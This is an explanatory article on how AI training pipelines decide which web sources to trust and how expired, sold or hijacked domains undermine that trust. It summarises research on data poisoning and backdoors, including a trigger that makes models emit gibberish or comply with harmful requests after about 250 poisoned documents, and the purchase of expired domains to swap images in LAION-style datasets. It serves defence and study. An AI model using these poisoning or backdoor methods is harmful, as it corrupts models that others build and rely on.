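# When trusted data sources change or are taken over: keeping AI training data reliable

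## How training-data pipelines decide which sources to trust

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get most of their knowledge from pretraining, a long first stage in which they learn to predict text, most of it from the public web. There is far more of this text than people can read. The Allen Institute for AI started with 252.6 billion web documents for its model *Olmo 3* (2025), whose data recipe it published. About 3.15 billion web documents ended up in the final training mix.

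Nobody can read everything that goes into a training dataset, so dataset builders judge sources (the sites, accounts and authors they take text or images from) by reputation. They favour domains that many other sites link to, posts that readers voted up, and text that resembles writing they already consider good. But they mostly check these things once, and a source can change at any time afterwards.

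*Source drift* is a change in what a source publishes while the same people control it or after they lawfully hand it over. For example, a publisher might sell a newspaper's site to a firm that fills it with advertising copy. *Source compromise* occurs when someone without the source's permission gains control of it or gets content published under its name, for instance with a stolen password. *Residual trust* is trust that stays attached to a domain or account after the party who earned it has gone. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that domain names are leased for short periods, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and whatever standing it had. Such a takeover is hard to classify as either drift or compromise, because the purchase is lawful but the old owner never agreed to it.

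### Why a few documents can matter

A poisoned document is a training item that someone has placed or altered to change how a model behaves. Earlier experiments gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an implausible amount of text. This more or less assumed that a handful of poisoned documents would have little effect among billions. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fixed the number of poisoned documents instead.

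The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They ran each of the 24 combinations of model size, data amount and number of poisoned documents three times, for a total of 72 models.

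The researchers planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. The model was meant to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They measured the result by perplexity, roughly how improbable a text is according to a language model, and counted a rise of more than 50 as visibly broken output. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack did not work. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both.

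Producing gibberish on command is a narrow behaviour, which the team chose because they could measure it without further training. They found that the effect also depended on the number of poisoned examples, rather than their percentage, in two other settings. In the first, they added a backdoor partway through the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch its output from English to German. In the second, they used fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training, to add a trigger that made a chat model comply with harmful requests.

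They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the realistic later training that turns a model into an assistant, or whether more complicated behaviours need more documents. There are hints on both. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of implanting false facts by fine-tuning on synthetic documents, models typically began to go along with the false fact only after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. The figure of 250 documents was found for one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The finding that extra clean data does not dilute a fixed set of bad documents as one would expect seems more likely to carry over. If it does, a source can be a tiny share of a corpus and still be worth checking. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply 0.04% of the tokens in Olmo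 3's mix, but that is 4.24 million documents.

### Getting into the crawl

Before a web page can enter a training dataset, a crawler, a program that follows links and stores what it finds, has to fetch it. Most of the web text in open datasets comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a crawl of more than two billion pages about once a month, according to its *About* page. The page also cites a Mozilla Foundation count in which at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 used filtered versions of Common Crawl's data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl's share was 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, the dataset behind Olmo 3, and 100% for two other open datasets, DCLM and FineWeb.

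Common Crawl cannot fetch everything, so it ranks domains by their links. Its main measure is harmonic centrality, for which Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* page gives the formula

$$H(v) = \sum_{u \neq v} \frac{1}{d(v,u)}$$

where $d(v,u)$ is the number of links on the shortest path between the domains $v$ and $u$. A domain one link away adds 1 to the score, a domain two links away adds ½, and one with no connecting path adds nothing. A high score means a place near the middle of the web's link structure. Common Crawl also computes PageRank, in which each domain divides its own score among the domains it links to. PageRank is easier to inflate with link farms, clusters of spam sites that link to one another, and harmonic centrality holds up better against them.

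A domain's rank determines how many of its addresses Common Crawl's crawler samples, the engineer Sebastian Nagel wrote in reply to Stegrell (2023) in *Mixture of questions*, a thread on Common Crawl's mailing list. In *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, Nagel (2022) explained that new addresses enter the crawler's database through a mix of ranking signals and chance, that each domain has its own limit, and that addresses the crawler has not come across for 13 months drop out.

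So the bridge article's chances depend largely on the standing of its whole domain. That standing is only a loose endorsement, because the links behind it can include technical ones. The first link graph that Common Crawl (2017) built in-house included every type of link, such as those to script libraries and web fonts. Common Crawl used it to rank 385 million hosts, although its crawler had visited only 17% of them in the three months concerned. Common Crawl recomputes the ranks regularly, but links to a domain that changes hands stay in place until someone removes them.

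*How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data for AI Ranking* (Burns, 2026) describes a free tool that search marketers use to track the ranks of about 18 million domains, hoping for a larger presence in AI training data.

### Lists and votes

Next, the pipeline checks the article's site against a blocklist. The pipeline in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) filters on the web address alone before any heavy processing, using an aggregated blocklist and a score for the address. The Olmo 3 team also begin with a blocklist, which covers spam and adult sites. If the engineering site is on the blocklist, the pipeline discards the article regardless of its text.

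Next, the pipeline applies mechanical rules about length, symbols, repetition and language, which have little to do with reputation. Together with the blocklist, these rules cut Olmo 3's pool by 84.6%. The team then remove duplicates, keeping the document with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-identical ones. A small edit to the bridge article, good or bad, can therefore replace the version that earned the site its reputation.

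An *allowlist* is a list of sources that builders accept with lighter checks or none. Builders seldom use the word, but they treat reference works this way. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, describes filtering Common Crawl by quality and then simply adding Wikipedia and two collections of books. The Olmo 3 team took Wikipedia from an older dataset, stripped the markup and dropped pages of 25 words or fewer. They describe no other filter for it.

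People can vet a list of sources carefully, but the work is slow. Common Crawl describes a vetted list of Arabic-language domains that researchers drew from 80 crawls. Ten native speakers each evaluated 3,000 domains, based on a sample of 20 articles per domain, which took about four months. One question in the follow-up analysis was which domains no longer contained any Arabic.

Votes are a form of human judgement that takes less work to collect. For WebText, the training set of GPT-2 (2019), OpenAI collected pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma, Reddit's tally of up and down votes. GPT-3's training data included an expanded version, WebText2. For code, some builders have kept only GitHub repositories with a minimum number of stars, which are public bookmarks from users. The Olmo 3 team use a code collection filtered for educational content. A vote is a judgement of the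 content as it was when the person voted, and the owner of a page can later rewrite it without changing the Reddit post's karma.

### Quality classifiers

The bridge article is now one of billions of remaining documents, most of which have no votes and appear on no list. Builders filter these with a *quality classifier*, a model that scores documents by how closely they resemble examples of good text, so they can drop the low-scoring ones. The scores depend largely on who chose the examples, and those choices have changed over the years.

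Wikipedia was an early yardstick. For *CCNet* (2019), researchers trained simple language models on Wikipedia in 48 languages and sorted web pages into three equal parts by how predictable those models found the text. The GPT-3 team went a step further and trained a classifier to tell WebText, Wikipedia and books from raw Common Crawl. They did not cut off sharply at some score. They kept a document with score $s$, between 0 and 1, if a random draw from a Pareto distribution came out above $1 - s$, which means that it survived with probability

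$$P(\text{keep}) = (2 - s)^{-\alpha}$$

With the original setting of $\alpha = 9$, a document with a perfect score was always kept, and one with a score of zero had a 1 in 512 chance of being kept. *The Pile* (2021), an open dataset, used the same method with a milder $\alpha = 3$, which kept about 24% of its crawled text; $\alpha = 9$ would have kept 6%. The filter's only positive examples came from OpenWebText2, an open counterpart to WebText, so Reddit votes influenced the filtering of pages that no Reddit user had voted on.

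*DataComp-LM* (2024), the project behind the DCLM dataset, used helpful answers instead of reference works as examples of good writing. The team trained fastText, a quick and simple classifier that works from words and short word sequences, on 200,000 good examples and 200,000 random web pages. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and half from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For ELI5, the team again relied on votes, pairing each question with its top-scoring answer and requiring at least three comments, a score of at least 0 for the question, and a score of at least 5 for the best comment. For Dolma 3, the Olmo 3 team kept this recipe and added two collections of chatbot conversations to the good examples.

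*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined the extreme scores of a classifier built the DCLM way. The pattern suggested that the classifier had learned to mark down news articles and other text that is not in question-and-answer form. The random web pages that served as bad examples included many well-written ones. Such a classifier might give the bridge article a lower score just because it is an article.

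FineWeb-Edu, a dataset released with *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), relies on grades instead of example texts. A large language model grades a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a small classifier is trained to predict those grades, because running the large model over a whole crawl would cost too much. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines both approaches, using the DCLM classifier alongside a second one trained partly on a language model's ratings of educational value.

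A quality filter may be trained to copy a model that was itself trained to copy another. For *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a Turkish model, a language model graded about 6,000 documents. A mid-sized model trained on those grades gave exactly the same grade 70.7% of the time, but could process only about 96 documents a second. So the team used the mid-sized model's keep-or-discard decisions on some 480,000 documents to train a fastText classifier, which was about 90 times faster and matched those decisions on 94.4% of new cases. Because the mid-sized model was an imperfect copy of the original language model, the 94.4% doesn't measure agreement with that model's grades, and it doesn't measure agreement with human judgements of quality either.

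These classifiers all work from the text of a page, without checking its author or its facts. Graf and colleagues found that nearly half of the pages with planted comments that reached Dolma 3's quality filter got through it.

### Extra weight

Pages that pass the filters can still be given different weights. GPT-3's developers set these weights by their own judgment of each source. During training, the model made 3.4 passes over Wikipedia, 2.9 over WebText2 and 0.44 over the filtered Common Crawl text, so it was trained on a Wikipedia sentence nearly eight times as often, on average, as on a sentence from the crawl.

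The Olmo 3 team chose its data mixture mostly by measurement rather than opinion. They trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, and tested them. They then fitted a statistical model to predict how well any given mixture would do, and used it to search for the best one. Wikipedia, counted together with Wikibooks, shrank from 3.69 billion tokens in the pool to 2.51 billion in the mix. A collection of mathematical web pages grew from 34 billion to 152 billion tokens through repetition.

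For ordinary web pages, the quality score sets the weight. The team divided the crawl into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality tiers, and repeated the higher tiers more often. In their example, they drop the bottom 40% of a topic and include the top 5% seven times. A pipeline like this depends less on a few well-known sources than GPT-3's did, and much more on the classifier that scores quality.

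### How the data reaches its users

Whether a later change at the engineering site can reach a model at all depends on how the dataset travels.

An *index dataset* is published as a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the content later. LAION-5B, for example, consists of five billion image addresses with captions. According to Carlini and colleagues, makers choose this form because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. Users may therefore download different content from what the makers saw. In *split-view poisoning*, an attacker changes the content behind a listed address after the makers saw it and before users download it. The makers can let users detect such changes by publishing a *cryptographic hash* for each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes.

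A *snapshot* is a stored copy of a changing source at a particular time. Wikipedia, for example, regularly publishes snapshots of itself. Later edits to the site don't alter a snapshot, which protects it from later tampering but also means it misses later corrections. An attacker can exploit this through *frontrunning poisoning*, making a malicious edit just before the snapshot is taken so that the copy keeps it after moderators remove it from the site. Snapshots also tend to stay in use for a long time. Olmo 3, released in late 2025, used a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

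A *crawl* is also a stored collection, and Carlini and colleagues class Common Crawl with the snapshots. But a crawler reaches pages at many different times, and builders pool many crawls. The Olmo 3 team used 104, ending in December 2024. If the engineering site was sold while these crawls were being collected, the dataset contains pages from before and after the sale under the same domain name.

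### Models that learn which sources to trust

Pipeline builders decide which sources to trust, but some experiments suggest that a model can also learn to rank sources during training.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on made-up aliases for famous people. Each statement, such as "this alias is Cleopatra", began with one of two tags, both random strings of characters. Statements with the first tag agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the data, while those with the second contradicted them. In the next round of training, the model got new aliases under both tags, with nothing to check them against. Afterwards, its answers followed the statements with the reliable tag more closely. They call this implicit meta-learning because nobody had trained the model to treat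 the tags differently in new material.

One variation comes close to residual trust. When the tags were a correct guide for 95% of the aliases in the first round, the model absorbed false statements with the reliable tag more than true statements with the unreliable one. But this is toy data, and the effects are small. On one test, statements with a brand-new tag did even better than those with the reliable tag, with no clear explanation.

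Labelling training documents can help a model learn more from the useful ones, and a web address can serve as the label. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on synthetic biographies mixed with seven times as much junk, and found that the junk cut the amount of useful knowledge a model could store by a factor of 20. Adding the same special token to every useful document reduced the loss to a factor of 2, although the model was never told which documents were useful. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used real web text and put each page's domain name in front of it for the first 90% of training, but not the last 10%. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched one trained normally on 240 billion.

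Gao and colleagues got similar benefits from scrambled addresses, and concluded that the names mainly help by grouping documents from the same source. The benefits therefore don't show that the model had learned which sources to trust. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found a speed-up only from fine-grained labels, and *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial grammars, found gains on long prompts but none on short ones. The names do acquire some meaning, however, since the model produced less toxic text when Gao and colleagues put Wikipedia's address in front of a prompt.

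All these experiments attached an explicit label to the documents, which standard pretraining does not do. When the only sign of credibility is in the text itself, it may have almost no effect. *Believe It or Not* tested synthetic documents rewritten to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none, and found no real difference in whether the model adopted the false fact. Consistency and repetition of the claim mattered much more.

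Trained models do favour some sources over others, whatever the cause. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) tested only eight news outlets, but found that models that handle images and text had built-in credibility ratings for them, some of which differed from professional ratings. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that a model's preferred sources are not those whose names most often appear near the phrase "journalistic standards" in common training corpora.

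### The trust signals compared

| Trust signal | What it measures | When it is measured | What can change afterwards without altering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link rank | How close a domain is to the rest of the web, by links | At each new link graph, from recent crawls | The domain's owner and content, as long as old links still point there |
| Blocklist or allowlist | Somebody's past judgement of a whole source | When the list's makers add or review the entry | The owner, the subject, even the language of the site |
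| Votes and stars | Readers' approval of a post, link or repository | When readers vote; builders read the total later | The page behind the link, the code, the person using the account |
| Quality score | Likeness of the wording to chosen examples | When the pipeline processes the stored text | The live page and its author; in an index dataset, also the content that users download |
| Source weight | Builders' opinion of a source, or its effect on small test models | When builders settle the mix | Individual documents within the source, if builders fetch a newer copy |
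| Source label learned in training | How useful earlier text under that label was for predicting other text | During training, where builders include labels | Who writes under the label, and whether it is still accurate |

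## Checking who controls a domain: expired, sold and hijacked addresses

Domain holders lease their names through companies called registrars and must keep renewing them. The rules for endings like .com and .org come largely from ICANN, the organisation that oversees the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory for matching names to machines.

*Echoes of the Past* (Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages by which a holder loses a domain name after a missed payment. The holder first has a grace period, commonly 30 to 45 days, to renew without a penalty. They can still get the name back during the next 30 days, and the name then waits five more days for deletion. After that, anyone can register it. National endings such as .uk and .de have their own rules, which vary widely.

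The registrar has to remind the holder twice before a domain expires and once after, but nobody has to tell anyone else. *Domains Do Change Their Spots* (Miramirkhani et al., 2022) points out that the internet has no built-in way to warn visitors that a different party now runs a domain. Encryption doesn't solve this, because the padlock in a browser confirms a connection to whoever controls the name, and after a re-registration that is the new holder. Browsers once supported a scheme that could detect a change of cryptographic key, but it fell out of use because it was hard to use and a mistake could make a site unreachable.

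Links, listings and allowlist entries that point to a site outlast its registration because other people keep them. A link is stored on the page of whoever wrote it, an allowlist entry in a data team's files, and a dataset index on the disk of everyone who has copied it. Each records the domain name but not who holds it, so it still matches after the domain changes hands. Help Net Security's *Zombie linkages are keeping expired domains trusted for years* describes research at the University of Southern California and the University of Twente, which found that even web certificates, which serve as proof of identity, can stay active after a domain has expired or changed hands.

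Looking up a domain's new holder often reveals little. The public registration records, known as WHOIS, used to include names and contact details, but registries now hide most of these for privacy. Muzammil and colleagues assume that a registration after full expiry means a new holder, because the old one had many chances to renew. This assumption seems reasonable.

People have long exploited expired domains. *Domain-Z* (Lever et al., 2016) identified 27,758 domains from public blacklists, and another 238,279 contacted by malware, that had expired and were then re-registered for malicious purposes over a six-year period. Because the study started from domains that were already suspect, its counts are little help in estimating how often this happens to reputable sites.

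### Buying a piece of a dataset

Lapsed domains give attackers a very direct way to poison an index dataset. The list of addresses is public, its makers seldom change it after release, and users download the content months or years later from whoever holds each domain by then. Carlini and colleagues measured how much split-view poisoning an attacker could afford by buying lapsed domains, assuming the attacker had little money or skill and no inside knowledge, only the published list.

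They studied ten image datasets and later added three newer ones. Each entry pairs an image's address with a caption or, in the three oldest datasets, with the name of the person whose face the image shows. A domain's new holder can replace the image but not the caption, because the caption is stored in the index.

The team counted a domain as expired only if four separate lookups found no DNS record of it, two in May 2022 and two that August, from data centres in different places. They counted an expired domain as buyable if at least one registrar had it on sale in August. They left out names that squatters already held for resale, since buying from a squatter is often slow and expensive. They then calculated what share of each dataset's images a buyer could control for a total of $1,000. The figures in the fifth column are minimums.

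| Dataset | Released | Images listed (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share that $1,000 would buy | Hashes of the image files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | Yes, from a later version |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | Yes |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | No |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | Added after the team's warning |
| CC12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | Added after the team's warning |
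| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | Added after the team's warning |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | Perceptual hashes only |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | Added after the team's warning |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | Added after the team's warning |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | Added after the team's warning |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% | No |
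| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% | No |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% | No |

Older datasets generally contain more expired domains. The share of a dataset's images that $1,000 would buy is harder to compare, because it also depends on the dataset's size. That sum would buy 0.61% of FaceScrub, or about 600 images, and 0.05% of LAION-400M, or about 200,000.

Even a newly released dataset can include expired domains that an attacker could buy. Carlini and colleagues tested COYO-700M on the day it came out, 30 August 2022, and found that 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total. The dataset's makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, and some of the domains had lapsed before they finished.

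The best-known finding from this work is that $60, at July 2023 prices, could buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for a year (about 41,000 and 75,000 images, respectively). The team used that share as a benchmark because earlier experiments had poisoned image models by altering 0.01% of the data or less. The price covers only getting the domains. The team separately tested what the images could do to a model and whether anyone would download them.

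### Who still downloads old datasets

Someone who bought LAION-400M's expired domains in 2023 could affect only copies of the dataset downloaded after the purchase. To find out whether people were still downloading older datasets, the team bought six expired domains from each of the original ten, three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random. They logged every request to these domains from August 2022.

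About 15 million requests arrived each month, and the team had to separate dataset downloads from requests by search engines, other crawlers and stray visitors. They counted a download only if a single IP address fetched at least 90% of the dataset's images on their six domains, including at least one from each. At least half of that address's requests to those domains also had to be for images in the dataset. For CC3M, these rules reduced 2,401 IP addresses to 64.

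By this count, an attacker holding the same domains could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. Carlini and colleagues write that they ran the server for twelve months but that the 800 downloads took place over six months, so the overall monthly rate is unclear. For individual datasets, they report minimums ranging from 2 to 29 downloads a month, with CC3M the highest.

The rules probably miss some downloads, such as those spread over several internet addresses. They also miss people who download only part of a dataset, which is how many people use the largest datasets. For example, LAION-Aesthetics consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en, so it includes lapsed domains from that dataset.

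The team's servers answered each image request with a "not found" message, so nobody received a poisoned image. The team also posted a notice on each domain offering to return it to its former owner if it had lapsed by accident, but no former owner got in touch. Carlini and colleagues searched CC3M and LAION-400M for signs that someone else had carried out such an attack and found none.

### The effect of a thousand swapped images

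The team then simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They picked captions whose images were on domains that someone could have bought for $1,000 in total, and replaced those images locally. They trained an OpenCLIP model on the altered copy. This type of model learns to match pictures with captions and can then label pictures it has never seen.

In one test, the researchers tried to make the model give a particular picture a wrong label, which they chose from ten categories of objects. They succeeded 60% of the time by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. In another, they tried to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag a particular harmless picture as unsafe for work. Replacing the same number of images worked more than 90% of the time.

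There was some reason to expect this attack to fail. Earlier attacks on such models used training sets of about 3 million images and let the attacker write the captions too. Here the dataset was more than 100 times larger and the captions were left unchanged. The result fits the later finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned items matters more than their share, although that work concerned text and a different kind of model. Each of the attack's two goals concerned one chosen picture rather than the model's general behavior, so an ordinary test of the finished model would be unlikely to reveal the attack.

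The domains would also have supplied far more than a thousand images. At 2023 prices, $60 bought control of about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, although not every image has a caption that suits an attacker's purpose.

### Hashes and what they cost

The simplest defence would be to publish the images themselves, but the makers' reasons for publishing only a list still apply. Carlini and colleagues instead recommend publishing a cryptographic hash of each image file, and suggest SHA-256, a widely used hash function. The user's download program computes the hash of each file it receives and discards the file if the hash doesn't match the published one.

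Checking hashes gives complete protection against later changes, but it also rejects images with harmless changes, which are common. The team compared the original CC3M files from 2018 with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Websites routinely recompress, crop or resize their images, or replace them with sharper versions, and any of these changes the hash.

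So enforcing the hashes in 2023 would have discarded 62% of the images still available and left a third of the original dataset. A strict check could also favour pages that nobody has touched in years, because maintained sites are more likely to have redesigned their pages and reprocessed their images.

A perceptual hash summarises what a picture looks like, so a resized or recompressed copy gets the same or nearly the same value. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes. They work well for matching pictures despite harmless changes, but they weren't designed to resist deliberate deception. Researchers have shown that an attacker can alter a different picture until its perceptual hash matches the expected one. A data team can still use perceptual hashes to find dead links and advertisements, where nobody is trying to hide the change. Carlini and colleagues conclude that they offer no meaningful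 protection against a deliberate swap.

A hash can reveal a changed image only if it is computed from the image itself. The makers of LAION-5B had released a version with hashes before the team contacted them, but they computed those hashes from the text of the address and the caption. Such hashes would reveal a change to the list, but not to the image at an address. Even a hash of the image can only reveal changes made after it was computed. The makers of a dataset collected over a year, like COYO-700M, would therefore have to hash each image when they first fetch it, because some of the domains may already have new holders by release day.

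After the team's warning, the maintainers of six datasets (CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B) began to publish SHA-256 hashes of the images. The team also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the download program behind about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains. This option was necessary because hashes help only if users check them. PubFig and FaceScrub had included hashes for years, but the team found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them, and for PubFig the user had to run the check separately.

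Users also have to trust the people who publish the hashes. Carlini and colleagues suggest public logs of each dataset's contents as a check on its maintainers. For material without a trusted original, they suggest accepting only what several independent sites agree on.

### The position since

The three 2023 datasets in the table all came out after Carlini and colleagues first published their findings, but none included cryptographic hashes. There seems to be no newer count of how many datasets include them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which closes a US government research programme on hidden behaviours in AI models, covers the purchase of expired dataset domains as part of the AI supply chain. It concludes that securing web-scale datasets "will need to become a priority".

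Large numbers of domains still lapse. Muzammil and colleagues counted 1.5 million re-registrations in 32 days in the summer of 2025, though most of those domains presumably never appeared in any dataset. Carlini and colleagues found more expired domains in older datasets, and an index published in 2021 or 2022 is now several years older than when they measured it. Unless someone has pruned its list, it probably has a larger share of dead addresses today.

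### Visitors that keep coming

Most text used to train language models comes from stored crawls, which a later buyer of a domain can't change. But the next crawl can collect the new owner's pages under the old name, so text data is also affected by how long other sites and services keep treating a lapsed domain as unchanged.

So and colleagues tested this by registering 201 expired domains in 2019, for $1,464.64 in total, or about $7 each. Specialised companies register the most valuable expired names within seconds of release, choosing them mostly for being short or ranking high in popularity lists. The team wanted names that these companies had passed over but that had been heavily used. To find them, it checked how often computers had looked up each name in DNS, which also picks up names that no person types.

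Over four months, the 201 domains received about 651 million requests from 5.5 million internet addresses. Any machine on the internet gets some automated traffic, so the team also ran 52 servers without domain names and treated every address that contacted one as a bot. They also identified bots using blocklists, hidden links that only a program would follow, and several other tests. At least half of the addresses that sent web requests still appeared to be looking for the old service.

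Individual domains varied widely around that average. On more than 95% of the domains, bots made up over 95% of the visiting addresses, and only 7% of the domains had more than 1% of visitors who seemed to come for the old service. One former file-sharing tracker, which helps users' programs find one another, attracted 2.5 million addresses. Another domain had served software that universities use to monitor their computer labs, and it received 144 million requests from just 52,000 addresses.

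The traffic didn't always fade. Visits to a former sports news site died away in less than a month, but requests to several services that other programs call automatically stayed steady for as long as the team watched. One cryptocurrency news site still loaded a script from one of the re-registered domains more than six months after the change. People stop visiting when they notice that a site has changed, but a program keeps calling the same address until somebody changes its code. A dataset downloader that works through a fixed list also keeps requesting the addresses on it.

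The study has two limits for someone assembling training data. About a fifth of the domains had been gambling sites and another sixth had some connection with crime, so the sample wasn't representative of an allowlist. The team also filtered out crawlers as background noise, although a new holder's text would enter a dataset through them. The figures show that old references can stay in use for months, but not how much text a crawler would collect from such a domain.

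### Old names on new text

People who take over a respected domain name usually want advertising money and may have no interest in AI training. They can still publish a large amount of machine-written text at an address with a good reputation.

The Hairpin was a small American blog whose editors included Jia Tolentino and Jazmine Hughes. In WNYC Studios' *Meet the Serbian DJ Running an AI Clickbait Business*, WIRED's Kate Knibbs remembers it as having few readers but a lot of influence on other writers. After it closed, a Serbian entrepreneur took over the name and filled the site with machine-generated articles. According to *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*, the Online Journalism Awards' summary of her reporting, he runs more than 2,000 such sites, including ones at the former addresses of Apple Daily, once a well-known Hong Kong newspaper, and an official Vatican website.

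A site like The Hairpin is a problem for the trust signals in a data pipeline. It had a modest audience, but other writers linked to it, and many of those links are probably in old articles that nobody will edit. A domain can so keep much of its link rank long after its readers have left.

A domain can be taken over without expiring, as happened to TUAW, The Unofficial Apple Weblog. The blog closed in 2015. In July 2024 it began publishing again, with AI-reworded articles from MacRumors and other Apple news sites (MacRumors, *Apple Blog TUAW Returns With Stolen Graphics and AI-Generated Content*, 2024). The new owner was an advertising agency in Hong Kong. The revived site said the agency had bought the name from a Yahoo company that year "without its original content" (quoted in Al-Sibai, *Sloppy Seconds*, 2024).

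If that account is right, the domain went from one paying holder to the next and never became available to the public. A data team that checked only for expired domains or gaps in the registration history would have found nothing wrong.

404 Media's *A beloved tech blog TUAW is now publishing AI articles* (2024) found that the new owners had also listed dozens of the blog's former journalists as its staff, with AI-generated portraits in place of their photographs. New articles appeared under the name of Christina Warren, who had left journalism to work for Microsoft and later GitHub and had written none of them. Warren said that the owners had rebuilt the archive by running the original articles through a summarising program and publishing the results under the names of real people who hadn't written them.

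So one event can be drift for a site and compromise for its authors. The sale of the domain was apparently lawful, but the journalists never agreed to have anything new published under their names. The rebuilt archive is probably the worse problem for training data. New articles about new products have recent dates, so a data team could exclude them by cutting the source off at the time of the sale. But a machine summary of a 2009 article, under an old headline and a real journalist's name, looks as if it was published before the sale, when the site was still trusted. A data team could exclude it by filtering on the date of the crawl, but not on the date shown on the page.

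### Hijacked subdomains of trusted organisations

In the cases so far, the domain's holder changed. But someone else can also take control of just a subdomain, such as news.example.org, while the organisation still holds the main domain, example.org.

Organisations often rent computing services from cloud companies and create a DNS record that points one of their subdomains to the rented service. When the project ends, they cancel the service but forget to delete the record, which is then called a dangling record. If someone else can claim the abandoned service under its old name, the subdomain leads visitors to that person's content, even though the organisation still pays for the domain and its main website works as usual.

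In February 2025, someone hijacked a subdomain of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The journalist Brian Krebs noticed pages advertising pornographic videos at an address under cdc.gov and alerted the security company Infoblox. Portal and Burton (2025), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Hijacking Forgotten DNS Records Enable Scam Actor*, traced the pages to a subdomain that, judging by its name, had once served a test application. The CDC had given up the cloud service behind it. Hundreds of pages quickly appeared there and ranked well in search results because of the CDC's standing.

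Infoblox calls the group or person responsible Hazy Hawk. Portal and Burton found that it had been doing the same to dozens of large organisations since at least December 2023, including government bodies, universities such as Berkeley and University College London, and companies such as Deloitte. One victim was a French government site for the Olympic Games, which the authorities had taken down after the event without deleting its DNS record. Hazy Hawk used some of the most trusted names on the internet to send people to scams and fake apps, a purpose Portal and Burton found surprisingly ordinary.

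A crawler could easily collect these pages as if they were legitimate. Hazy Hawk copied pages from respected sites, including the New York Times and the American broadcaster PBS, and changed them to send visitors elsewhere. Portal and Burton think the copies were probably meant to deceive automated crawlers, since most of the content looked legitimate to a program, while a human reader would soon notice something was wrong. Hazy Hawk also put a simple site about thermostats and smart homes on a hijacked subdomain of the manufacturer Honeywell. A quality classifier judges wording, so it would be unlikely to reject such a page.

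The pages also showed different content to different visitors. Someone who followed one of the CDC links through a VPN, a service that hides a visitor's location, saw only a message saying that a proxy had been detected. Visitors with a home internet connection went through a series of scam pages that varied with their device and location. A data team that opens a suspicious address from its office or a rented server may therefore see something quite different from what its crawler stored.

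Universities have had the same problem on a larger scale. In April 2026 the security consultant Alex Shakhov reported hijacked subdomains at more than 30 universities, including MIT, Harvard and Stanford. Google had indexed the pornographic spam on them, according to EdScoop's *Threat actor hijacked subdomains at 30+ major universities, researcher found* (2026). Rudgers (2026), in *Dangling CNAMEs*, attributes the takeovers to abandoned DNS records of the same kind as the CDC's. Builders therefore can't safely trust every address that ends in .edu. Only eligible institutions can register a .edu name, but that check applies to the university's own registration, and the spammers never had to register anything under .edu.

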